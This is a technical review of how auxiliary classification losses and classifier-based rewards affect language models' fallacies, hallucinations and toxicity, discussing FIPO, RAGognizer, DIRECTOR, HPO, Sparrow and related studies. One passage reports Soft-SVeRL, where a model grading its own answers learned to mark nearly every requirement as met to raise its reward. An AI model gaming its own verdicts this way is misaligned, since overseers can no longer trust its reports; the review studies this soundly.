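GPT-4 preferred FIPO more strongly, choosing its argument over the SFT model's in 63.5% of cases on Llama-2 and 68% on Mistral, compared with 52.5% and 51.5% for CPO. GPT-4 also often preferred arguments from models with high fallacy rates. On Llama-2, DPO won 61% of its comparisons despite a fallacy rate of 31%, while PPO won 49% with a rate of 26%. The win rate and the fallacy rate evidently measure different things, even when GPT-4 judges both.

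### What the ablations can establish

Mouchel and colleagues report two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Both gave much higher fallacy rates than the full method's 17%.

Replacing FIPO's weighted classification loss with an unweighted one raised the fallacy rate to 29%, compared with 28% for plain CPO, which has no classification loss. Adding a head and training it to name fallacies with the unweighted loss therefore did not measurably improve the model's own arguments. Any improvement of FIPO over CPO seems to depend on how the loss is weighted.

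It is less clear why the weights matter so much, because the unweighted term may also have been about 17 times as strong, equivalent to a lambda of about 5. A larger lambda reduced fallacies in the team's tuning runs, so excessive strength isn't an obvious explanation for the extra fallacies, but the team tried nothing close to 5. If the strength was in fact the same, the weights changed only the emphasis, raising faulty generalisation's share of the loss on fallacious arguments from 18% to 34%. It would be surprising if this change alone lowered the fallacy rate from 29% to 17%. A breakdown of the 29% by type would help, but the team gives only the total.

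The second ablation used a dataset with equal numbers of each fallacy, and the rate rose to 37.5%. That is 12 more arguments than the SFT baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. The authors take the result as evidence for keeping the natural mix of fallacies. However, to equalise the types they had to cut the data to 2,522 examples, less than a third of the original, so with the same number of passes over the data the model gets less than a third as much training.

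Equal frequencies also make the frequency weights equal, so this run loses the weighting as well as most of the data. The unweighted run's 29% is therefore a fairer comparison than FIPO's 17%. Testing whether the mix itself matters would have required a third run on 2,522 examples drawn at random from the full dataset.

Two other controls would have been even more informative. One is a head that predicts only "fallacy" or "not a fallacy", which would show whether the type names add anything. The other is a head trained on shuffled labels. If that also lowered the fallacy rate, the benefit would have to come from something other than the information in the labels, such as a change in how the objective behaves during training. The paper reports neither control, so the comparison between FIPO and CPO shows that the added term as a whole helped, but not that knowledge of fallacy types was the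 reason.

### New topics

Mouchel and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 models, without retraining them, on 100 topics from Debatepedia, a different collection of debates. With 100 topics, each percentage is also the number of arguments.

| Debatepedia, Llama-2 | SFT | DPO | PPO | CPO | KTO | FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy rate | 58 | 61 | 52 | 63 | 44 | 45 |
| Faulty generalisation | 17 | 20 | 17 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
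| Fallacy of relevance | 12 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Appeal to emotion | 7 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Win rate against SFT | – | 59 | 54 | 43 | 55 | 62 |

FIPO still did better than CPO (45% against 63%), and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. But faulty generalisation, which accounted for the whole improvement on the original topics, was no less common than with SFT (18 against 17). Most of the improvement over SFT came from fallacies of relevance, which dropped from 12 to none.

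This result weakens the explanation based on weights. If the large weight had taught the model what an overgeneralisation is, some of that would probably have carried over to new topics. Perhaps the model instead learned to avoid the particular kind of generalisation common in ExplaGraphs-style arguments. The sample is too small to rule out a modest reduction.

KTO reached 44% without error labels, so a low fallacy rate on these topics need not come from the classification loss. Appeals to emotion increased with DPO, PPO and CPO as well as with FIPO, so the cause is more likely to be preference training in general, or the data these methods share, than the classification loss.

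### Describing fallacies in the prompt

Before any of this training, the team tried asking the models to avoid fallacies. They tested ChatGPT and the original Llama-2 and Mistral on 100 topics, using two prompts for each. The first prompt contained only the topic and stance. The second also defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model not to commit one.

The fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21% for Llama-2, from 38% to 18% for Mistral and from 21% to 14% for ChatGPT. For a version of Llama-2 that could look up Wikipedia passages, it fell from 37% to 19%. The reduced rates are close to FIPO's 17% and 19.5%, and this approach requires no training data, labels or classification head. But the two experiments used different topics, and 21 fallacies in 100 arguments is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 30%, so the results don't show which approach is better.

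The prompt and the training also reduced different errors. For Llama-2, the prompt cut circular reasoning from 29 cases to 5 but faulty generalisation only from 13 to 9. Mistral's improvement was almost entirely in circular reasoning, which fell from 21 to 2. Combining FIPO with such a prompt might produce the fewest fallacies, but Mouchel and colleagues don't report that combination. They set the prompt aside to study how well models argue without assistance.

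Faulty generalisations became more common after supervised fine-tuning. They made up 13% of the original Llama-2's arguments with the plain prompt and 27.5% after fine-tuning. Mistral's share rose from 10% to 23%. The topics again differ, but the increases are large enough that fine-tuning is the likely cause. A model that imitates the short, unqualified claims in ExplaGraphs will make many sweeping statements. Fine-tuning also seems to have almost eliminated Llama-2's circular reasoning, which fell from 29% to 1%.

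If that is right, much of FIPO's success comes from correcting a fault that the first stage of training introduced or made worse. FIPO's 7% on Llama-2 is still below the original model's 13%, but that improvement is much smaller than the drop from 27.5%. It remains an open question whether FIPO would help a model that had never learned this habit.

### Newer models

No other group appears to have published a replication of FIPO's training, on these models or newer ones. The closest thing to a retest is a side experiment in *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 to write supporting arguments on 400 debate topics, probably the same ones Mouchel and colleagues used for testing. Neither model had been specially trained to avoid fallacies. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 94.1% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 92.2% of GPT-4's as logically sound.

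That would put their fallacy rates at about 6% and 8%, less than half of FIPO's on Llama-2. The judge and the prompts were different, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, a strong model arguing about an ordinary topic may make few fallacies for a method like FIPO to remove. The fallacy rate also depends heavily on what the model has to argue for. When Shen and colleagues made the same models defend factual falsehoods, such as the claim that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, only 24.6% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9% of GPT-4's were sound.

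The main part of their benchmark, LoFa, measures whether fallacies persuade a model. The model must first answer a factual question correctly and keep its answer when faced with a bare false claim. It then faces up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer, and the score is the share of cases in which it never switches to that answer. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 89% on average, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about 60%. Resistance varied greatly by fallacy. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted 81% of slippery-slope arguments but only 39% of appeals to authority. These models are now old, since Shen and colleagues ran the closed ones between May and July 2025.

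*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether newer models will write a fallacy on request. The requests covered personal attacks, red herrings (changing the subject) and whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing). Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 53%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 produced a fallacy more than 99% of the time. Refusals depended much more on how the request was phrased than on the claim under discussion. All four models can evidently produce these fallacies, but the results don't show how often they commit one by accident, which is what FIPO tries to reduce.

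The problem may not disappear as models improve. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests models on formal reasoning problems where a theory of human reasoning predicts particular mistakes. Models with higher general ability ratings did not tend to give more correct answers or fewer fallacious ones. However, the problems were designed to provoke errors and the models are from 2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about the everyday arguments of models in late 2026.

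Measuring a low fallacy rate is also difficult because detectors still make many mistakes. At Touché (2026), an argument analysis competition, the best system for deciding whether an argument is fallacious had a macro F1 score of 0.807 on the original texts. Macro F1 accounts for both missed fallacies and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The best score on an enhanced version of the texts was 0.957, but simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached about 0.88 there, so the enhancement probably made the answers easier to guess from the wording.

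False alarms matter most when real fallacies are rare. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, gave current models news comments that an existing dataset labels as free of fallacies. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of them as fallacious, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9%. Both figures are higher than the 17% of FIPO's arguments that GPT-4 flagged. With a judge that error-prone, a further drop from 17% to 10% could come from a change in style as easily as from better logic.

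## Whether learning to recognise an error stops a model making it

FIPO depends on the hypothesis that a model will write less bad text if training makes its hidden states differ more clearly between good and bad text. Fallacy rates alone can't test this, because they describe only the finished arguments. Research on hallucination offers better tests, since several teams have measured both how well a model's hidden states reveal an error and what the model then writes.

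### Why recognition might or might not carry over

Each layer of a language model builds on the hidden states from the layer below, so a layer can treat supported and unsupported claims differently only if those states differ. Training that makes the states more distinct makes this easier. But as with FIPO, the classification loss doesn't reward the model for using the difference when it writes.

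The main objection is that a model can encode an error and still make it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long factual answers. Linear probes are single-layer classifiers that read a model's hidden states without changing the model. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 86.7%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%. The model had written all these fabrications itself, although the probe could detect them fairly reliably from its hidden states.

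This doesn't quite show that the model "knew" beforehand. The probe scores each word using the hidden state that the model computes after choosing it, so recognising an error could only change later words. The team's stronger detectors also worked almost as well on text by other models, which suggests that part of the signal comes from features of fabricated text that any reader could detect.

Information in the hidden states may also be hard for the model to express. When Obeso and colleagues asked the models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 58% to 68%. Fine-tuning the models to answer that question barely helped.

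*Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) measured the gap between recognising and writing within a single small model. Its method, Direct Preference Heads, adds a head that turns the final layer's hidden state at an answer's last token into a score. Training gives equal weight to the head's loss and the loss from a cautious variant of DPO. The head's loss treats "preferred" and "dispreferred" as two classes and targets 90% confidence, so scores settle near +2.2 for preferred answers and −2.2 for dispreferred ones.

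The model then answered multiple-choice questions in two ways, by the probability it gave each option and by the head's score. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the head was right 59.4% of the time and the probabilities 44.8%. The same network therefore recognised the right ending more often than it favoured writing it. Across seven commonsense tests the head's lead was smaller, at 60.2% to 57.1%, and on two of them the probabilities did better.

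A trained head can also be less accurate than the model's own probabilities. When Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained only a head on a frozen Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters, the head scored 46.6% on reading comprehension, compared with 68.1% using the model's own probabilities.

### RAGognizer

The most favourable evidence for the hypothesis comes from *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026). *RAGognizer* studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using passages from a search system. A hallucination in this setting is anything in the answer that the passages don't support.

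The study used 4,623 prompts built from Wikipedia statements whose sources postdate 23 May 2024, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Half the prompts include passages that contain the answer, while the rest include passages that are only similar in topic, and there the model should decline to answer. Four open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Mistral-7B) responded to every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated words in all 18,492 responses. On 100 responses, these labels agreed well with one human annotator's.

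The training uses no preference pairs. It adds a hallucination head to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_t \mathrm{BCE}(\hat p_t, d_t), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

Here $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $d_t$ is 1 if that token is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The head's estimate of the probability that $d_t = 1$ is $\hat p_t$, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. Both sums cover only the response's tokens.

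The head is a three-layer network attached to the model's middle layer. Its gradient reaches only the LoRA adapters in the lower half of the model. The upper half learns from the language-modelling term alone, but it works on the hidden states that the lower half has learned to separate. FIPO's head sits on the last layer, so no later layers can use the separation.

The table compares the original models with the jointly trained ones, and with a version of Llama-2 that Ridder and colleagues fine-tuned without a head on reference answers. The last two rows are calculated from the published refusal rates and the published accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse.

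| | Llama-2-7B original | Llama-2-7B text only | Llama-2-7B with head | Qwen3-4B original | Qwen3-4B with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 56.98% | 43.83% | 13.29% | 5.57% | 3.59% |
| – when the passages contain the answer | 43.02% | 60.89% | 15.53% | 8.25% | 5.50% |
| – when they don't | 70.94% | 26.78% | 11.06% | 2.89% | 1.69% |
| Refusal rate (ideal: 50%) | 23.04% | 66.63% | 45.21% | 45.17% | 46.79% |
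| – when the passages contain the answer | 10% | 58% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| – when they don't | 36% | 75% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

A model could reach the ideal refusal rate by refusing at random, so it is more informative to look at which questions it refused. Llama-2 with the head refused 87% of the questions it should have refused and only 4% of the others. About two-thirds of its improvement came from prompts without an answer, where it had mostly learned to decline. The remaining third came from answerable prompts, where it hallucinated much less than the original model but also refused less often, so more frequent refusals can't explain that part.

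The text-only model is a poor baseline. It refused 58% of the answerable questions and attempted only 42%, yet the annotator found hallucinations in 61% of its responses to them. The annotator must therefore have counted some refusals as hallucinations, presumably because it is false to say that the passages lack the answer.

Joint training also made hallucinated tokens easier to distinguish from supported ones in the hidden states, as intended. At Llama-2's middle layer, the AUROC for this distinction rose from 78.9% to 89.6%. Text-only training didn't improve the AUROC, and lowered it to 73.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The head's loss directly optimises this separation, so the rise confirms that the loss worked, but not that better separation caused the better answers. The original Llama-2 hallucinated in most of its responses even with an AUROC of 78.9%.

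### Which texts the joint run imitated

How much of the effect can be attributed to the head depends on the texts used in the language-modelling term. Token labels exist only for the four models' responses, and the formula applies both terms to the same labelled response. The joint run therefore trained the model to imitate those responses, while the text-only run trained it to imitate reference answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ridder and colleagues mention no step that excludes hallucinated words from the language-modelling term, so that term apparently made those words more likely too.

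The two runs differ in their training texts as well as in the head, so the gap between 43.83% and 13.29% doesn't measure the head's contribution. The right control would be a run on the same responses with lambda set to zero, which the paper doesn't report.

The published description doesn't make clear which texts Llama-2 trained on. If it trained only on its own responses, imitation should have changed little, because it was already likely to produce them, and nearly all the improvement would be due to the classification head. If it trained on all four models' responses, it could have learned from better models when to decline. Llama-2's own hallucinated responses would make up about 14% of that mix (a quarter of 57%), slightly more than the 13.29% hallucination rate it ended with. But a model that always picks the most probable next token tends to reproduce the most common behaviour in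 its training data, so it can hallucinate less often than that data does.

The smaller improvement on Qwen3-4B is harder to explain by imitation. Qwen3-4B wasn't one of the four models, so it probably trained on their responses. With Llama-2's included, at least 14% of those responses contained hallucinations, compared with 5.57% of Qwen3-4B's own. Copying them should have made it worse, but its hallucination rate fell to 3.59%. That is about 55 fewer hallucinated responses among roughly 2,800 test prompts, too large a drop to be chance. I take this as modest evidence that the head itself helps, although it also suggests that a newer model has much less to gain.

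The side effects look small, but the team checked only a few. On Llama-2, the share of well-formed responses fell from 99.9% to 98.4%, and relevance barely changed. They did not test the models on anything unrelated to hallucination.

### Better detection with almost the same text

Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters together with their probes, and measured how much this changed the model's writing. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. KL divergence measures how much the adapted model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's, and zero means no difference. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

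| Training | Detection AUROC | KL divergence | Win rate against the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only, model frozen | 85.4% | 0 | 50% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, probe loss only | 89.4% | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, equal weight on language modelling | 88.8% | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| Adapters, equal weight on a KL penalty | 89.0% | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

With the KL penalty, detection kept 90% of its improvement while the output probabilities hardly changed. Better internal separation therefore doesn't have to change what a model writes. But the penalty is meant to prevent such a change, so this experiment doesn't show that separation usually improves without affecting the output. The team also measured the divergence on general requests, so they could have missed a shift on factual questions.

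Without any penalty, the text did change, mostly for the worse. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw a more extreme version in *CLSGen* when they fine-tuned a language model purely as a classifier. From the start of training, the labels it wrote in its text agreed less and less with its classification head's predictions. After the eleventh epoch it could hardly write at all, and typical output began "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom". To remedy this, they added a text-generation loss with equal weight. A classification loss can alter a model's writing through the shared weights, but whether the writing improves seems to depend on the rest of the objective.

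In the probe experiments, Obeso and colleagues noticed that some models trained with weak regularisation became more cautious, which hints at beneficial transfer. One gave the wrong name for a referee, as the original model had, but added that it could not confirm the name. Another cited studies on collagen, then said in the reference list that it could not find them. In both cases the doubt came after the fabrication, as one would expect if the model recognises an invented detail only after writing it. The team calls these few examples anecdotal, and weak regularisation also made answers worse overall.

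### Where the head sits and whether it stays

A designer can avoid relying on transfer by keeping the head and letting it influence generation directly. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, did this before preference optimisation became common. Their classification head estimates, for every word the model might write next, the probability that the text would remain acceptable. The model then multiplies the two predictions:

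$$P(y_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(y_t)\;P_{\text{class}}(\text{acceptable}\,|\,y_t)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the language model gives an insult a probability of 0.2 and a neutral word 0.1, while the head gives them acceptability scores of 0.1 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.02 and 0.09, so the neutral word becomes 4.5 times as likely as the insult. With $\gamma = 5$, which the team used for its safety tests, it becomes nearly 30,000 times as likely.

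On toxic prompts, a separate classifier judged 60.7% of the original chatbot's replies safe and 90.3% of DIRECTOR's. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the classifier head, 77.5% were judged safe. They attribute the lower score to a weaker head, so joint training seems to have helped by improving recognition. The 90.3% result does not show that the language model itself had learned to avoid toxic replies, because the head was still filtering its words. The language model's ordinary next-word prediction became slightly worse in some experiments.

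The designs differ in what the labels cover as well as in the head's position and later use.

| Method | What the label covers | Head's position | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPO | Whole argument | Final layer, last token | None |
| RAGognizer, by Ridder and colleagues | Each token | Middle layer | Optional warning signal |
| Direct Preference Heads, by Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović | Whole answer | Final layer, last token | Chooses among finished answers |
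| DIRECTOR, by Arora and colleagues | Each possible next token | Final layer | Changes each word's probability |
| Probes with adapters, by Obeso and colleagues | Tokens in names, dates and similar items | About 95% of the way up | Warns, or stops the answer |

Labels on individual tokens are probably better suited to changing what a model writes. They train the hidden states that the model uses partway through an answer, when the rest of the answer can still change. A label on the last token, as in FIPO, reaches those states only indirectly. But token labels are harder to produce and often too broad. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore began by training on every token and gradually shifted to a loss that requires only one high score within a fabricated item.

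It is less clear which layer the classification head should be attached to. In models trained only to detect hallucinations, Ridder and colleagues found the final layer slightly better than the middle one (93.7% against 93.1% AUROC on Qwen3-4B). No experiment covered here compares how the two positions affect the generated text, and the indirect evidence conflicts. RAGognizer's large improvement came with a middle-layer head, whereas the more cautious answers in the probe experiments appeared only with a final-layer head.

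A network that both writes text and detects errors is slightly worse at detection. When Ridder and colleagues dropped the language-modelling part, detection improved by 0.4 points on Qwen3-4B and by 3.2 points on the much smaller Gemma-3-270M.

Keeping the classification head also has drawbacks. Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B abandon an answer whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. On a test of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to under 10%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. A head that only scores finished answers leaves the model just as likely to write bad ones. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović say the main limitation of their method is that the head can detect harmful output but not prevent it.

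### Training models to check answers

Another test of transfer is to train a model to judge solutions and see whether it gets better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using reinforcement learning on maths problems with three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The model is given a problem and one of its own recent answers, and gets a reward for correctly judging whether the answer is right. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that always gives the same verdict is rewarded only half the time.

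| Average accuracy on six maths tests | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Trained on checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both tasks in every training step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Alternating phases of solving and checking | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to check answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the 7B model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Training the 1.5B model to solve problems barely improved its accuracy at judging another model's solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to check raised that accuracy to 62.3%.

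Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue. The model trained to check reached the right answer more often than the original model or the one trained to solve, so in this test learning to recognise errors did change what a model wrote next.

However, in this kind of checking the model gives its verdict in words and can reason before giving it, so it probably reworks much of the problem and gets practice at solving it. A classification head that reads a hidden state provides no such practice.

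The run that combined both tasks in every step is the closest equivalent to an auxiliary loss, and it had little effect on accuracy. Compared with training on solving alone, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on the smallest model, stayed the same on the middle one and fell by 1.7 points on the largest. Alternating the tasks worked better at all three sizes. The differences are small and some of the tests have few problems, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or subjects other than maths.

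The source of the examples seems to matter too. *V1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write code and compare solutions. Training it to compare its current solutions worked better on every benchmark than training it on solutions collected beforehand from the original model. The tested system also used its comparisons to choose a final answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model wrote better code. But it suggests a weakness in FIPO and RAGognizer, whose labelled examples stay fixed while the policy changes.

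Checking answers can also help without transfer through shared hidden states. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a verifier selects which of the generator's answers to train on. Updating the verifier alongside the generator gave 18.2% accuracy on the 2025 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 9.8% when the verifier stayed frozen.

Sharing parameters can be harmful if the model's verdicts also serve as its reward. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both wrote answers and judged whether they met each requirement. It learned to mark almost every requirement as met, which raised its reward without improving its answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped by about 19 points within 400 training steps.

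## Using a classifier's score as a reward or penalty

Instead of hoping that a model which recognises an error will avoid it, a developer can penalise the error directly. A separate classifier reads each answer the policy writes and estimates the probability $c(x,y)$ that it contains the error. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

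where $r$ is the preference reward and the KL term keeps the policy close to the reference model. Suppose $\lambda = 2$. An answer with a reward of 1.5 and an error probability of 0.9 scores −0.3, while a duller answer with a reward of 1.0 and an error probability of 0.1 scores 0.8. The policy learns to write the duller one.

Unlike FIPO's classification loss, this penalty depends on what the policy itself writes. Errors the policy never makes therefore have no effect on training.

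A direct penalty doesn't necessarily work better, though. The PPO baseline in the fallacy experiments used a fallacy classifier as its reward and still produced more fallacies than FIPO.

### Why the gradient stops at the text

In FIPO, every step from the parameters to the loss is a smooth function, so the loss is differentiable with respect to the parameters. A penalty on generated text adds a step that can't be differentiated, because the policy has to choose discrete words before the classifier can score them.

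Suppose the policy gives "all" a probability of 0.6 and "some" 0.4, and the program writes "all" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the probability of "all". Raising that probability to 0.601 almost never changes the word, so the classifier receives the same text and returns the same score. The score's derivative with respect to the policy's parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist at the point where the word changes.

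The average penalty does change smoothly, because it is a sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its score. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[c(x,y)] = \sum_y c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

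This is the policy gradient, which Lambert derives in a more general form. To estimate it, the program samples answers, scores them and multiplies each score by the gradient of that answer's log-probability. It never differentiates the classifier, so the classifier can be anything that returns a number, including another company's model.

The estimate is noisy. For example, suppose a policy with a single parameter $u$ makes the error with probability $p = \sigma(u) = 0.3$. The exact gradient of the average penalty is $p(1-p) = 0.21$. An answer with the error contributes 0.7 and an answer without it contributes 0, which average to 0.21 over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 0.3 from every score changes the contributions to 0.49 and 0.09. Their average is still 0.21, but the variance is about a third as large.

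A common baseline is the average score of the other answers the policy wrote to the same prompt. If all the answers get the same penalty, it has no effect on the update. With eight answers per prompt and the 34.5% fallacy rate of the fine-tuned Llama-2, about 97% of prompts would produce at least one fallacy to learn from. At an error rate of 1%, only 8% would. Reinforcement learning therefore suits common errors better than rare ones, whereas every pair in FIPO's dataset contains a fallacy.

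Weighted likelihood uses answers that already exist. The developer scores them and trains the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones more strongly. This is a form of *offline* reinforcement learning, meaning that the policy learns from a fixed dataset instead of sampling new answers of its own.

### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, add a weighted-likelihood term to a preference objective. Their method, HPO, maximises

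$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\kappa A(x,y)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

$L_{\text{KTO}}$ is the objective of KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. $R$ is the auxiliary reward, and $V$ is a small network's estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, so the *advantage* $A$ is positive for answers that do better than expected. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weights favour these answers. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 5 (the paper calls them $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, respectively). The paper's pseudocode applies the 0.5 to the preference term instead, which would make the auxiliary term four times as strong relative to the preference term.

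The network for $V$ is a head on the language model, like FIPO's classifier, but Badrinath and colleagues block the $V$ network's gradient from reaching the policy.

The auxiliary reward combines two goals. The reading-level reward $R_1$ is 1 for text at US fourth-grade level or below and falls steadily to 0 at ninth grade. For the safety reward $R_2$, a toxicity classifier estimates the probability of insults, threats, obscenity and similar faults, and the reward is presumably 1 minus the highest of them. (The printed formula uses the lowest, which would reward an insulting answer for not being a threat.) The total is

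$$R = 0.95\,R_1 + 0.05\,R_2.$$

These numbers largely determine what the policy can learn from HPO. If $V = 0.5$, a harmless answer gets a weight of $e^{2.5} = 12.2$ at fourth-grade level and $e^{-2.25} = 0.11$ at ninth-grade level, so the policy imitates the simpler answer 116 times as strongly. But if two answers have the same reading level, and one is harmless and the other certainly toxic, their rewards differ by only 0.05, and the toxic answer still gets 78% of the harmless one's weight.

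Every weight is positive, so the auxiliary term never directly lowers an answer's probability. It trains the model to imitate bad answers less strongly than good ones, and only KTO can directly make bad answers less probable. HPO therefore doesn't penalise the model for producing bad answers in the way that $J(\theta)$ does.

Badrinath and colleagues trained five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows results for the two Llama models, both from 2023.

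| | 7B SFT | 7B KTO | 7B HPO | 13B SFT | 13B KTO | 13B HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers above ninth-grade level | 26.4% | 37.5% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| More unsafe than the dataset's answer | 14.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4 win rate against the dataset's answer | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 44.4% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for reading level and win rate, and 5 for safety. HPO's improvement over KTO in reading level is clearly larger than chance would explain. But KTO had made the models' answers harder to read, and HPO only brings them back to about where they were after supervised fine-tuning.

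Plain fine-tuning on the dataset might have had the same effect. Setting $\kappa$ to zero would test this, because every weight would be 1 and the auxiliary term would be plain fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't report that control.

Other runs suggest the reward does matter. When the team optimised reading level alone on the 13B model, 48.7% fewer answers exceeded a ninth-grade level than with KTO. Based on KTO's rate in the table, that would be about 18% of answers, compared with 26% for the fine-tuned model. Using only the weighted-likelihood term, with an added reward for preferred answers, cut the share to 12.5%, but the GPT-4 win rate fell to 30.6%.

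There is little evidence that HPO reduces toxicity. Its gains over KTO are within the margin of error, and on one of the smaller models, Pythia-2.8B, it did slightly worse than KTO. The safety test covers only the most toxic 5% of 512 prompts, or about 26, and the classifier that supplied the training reward also scored the results. Only 5% of the reward depended on safety, so a large effect would have been surprising.

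HPO also reduced overlong answers, a problem that neither reward targets. On Pythia-6.9B, about half of KTO's answers were more than five times as long as the dataset's, while HPO's were about the same length as the dataset's on average. GPT-4 preferred HPO's answers to the dataset's in 28.0% of cases, against 11.7% for KTO's. This is likely because HPO trains the model to imitate the dataset, much as CPO's extra term keeps its preferred answers probable.

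### From Sparrow to rule-based rewards

Researchers used classifier scores in the reward before HPO, usually by scoring text that the policy had just written. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe an early example, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and paid people to try to make the chatbot break a particular rule. They used the results to train a 70-billion-parameter classifier that estimates whether the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation.

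Sparrow's reward is the preference score plus the average rule score, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. Glaese and colleagues first rescale the preference and rule scores to a similar spread, which serves the same purpose as choosing lambda. The finished system also picks the best of eight candidate replies, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Training on preferences alone had increased rule violations.

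*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate reward model for each of three error types in long answers. The first detects irrelevant or repetitive phrases, and the second, sentences with false or unsupported facts. Both give +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one. The third scores the whole answer for missing information. The policy gets each score at the end of the segment it applies to, so the reward indicates both the type of error and where it is.

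When the policy was trained with these rewards, 81.6% of its sentences passed the factual reward model, compared with 78.1% when it was trained on a single overall preference score. The factual reward model had also supplied the training reward, but human annotators also found fewer factual errors in the answers.

An ablation by Wu and colleagues provides the kind of evidence about error types that the FIPO experiments lack. When they removed the factual reward model, the share of sentences passing its check fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on their development questions, while the relevance score rose from 0.516 to 0.716. The policy had begun to answer directly without using the supplied passages, and it fabricated more content. In this setting, the separate factual reward clearly controlled factual errors. The experiment also shows that the rewards compete, so reducing one fault can increase another.

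At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced trained classifiers with a prompted language model. It answers yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it refuses or whether it uses judgmental language. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

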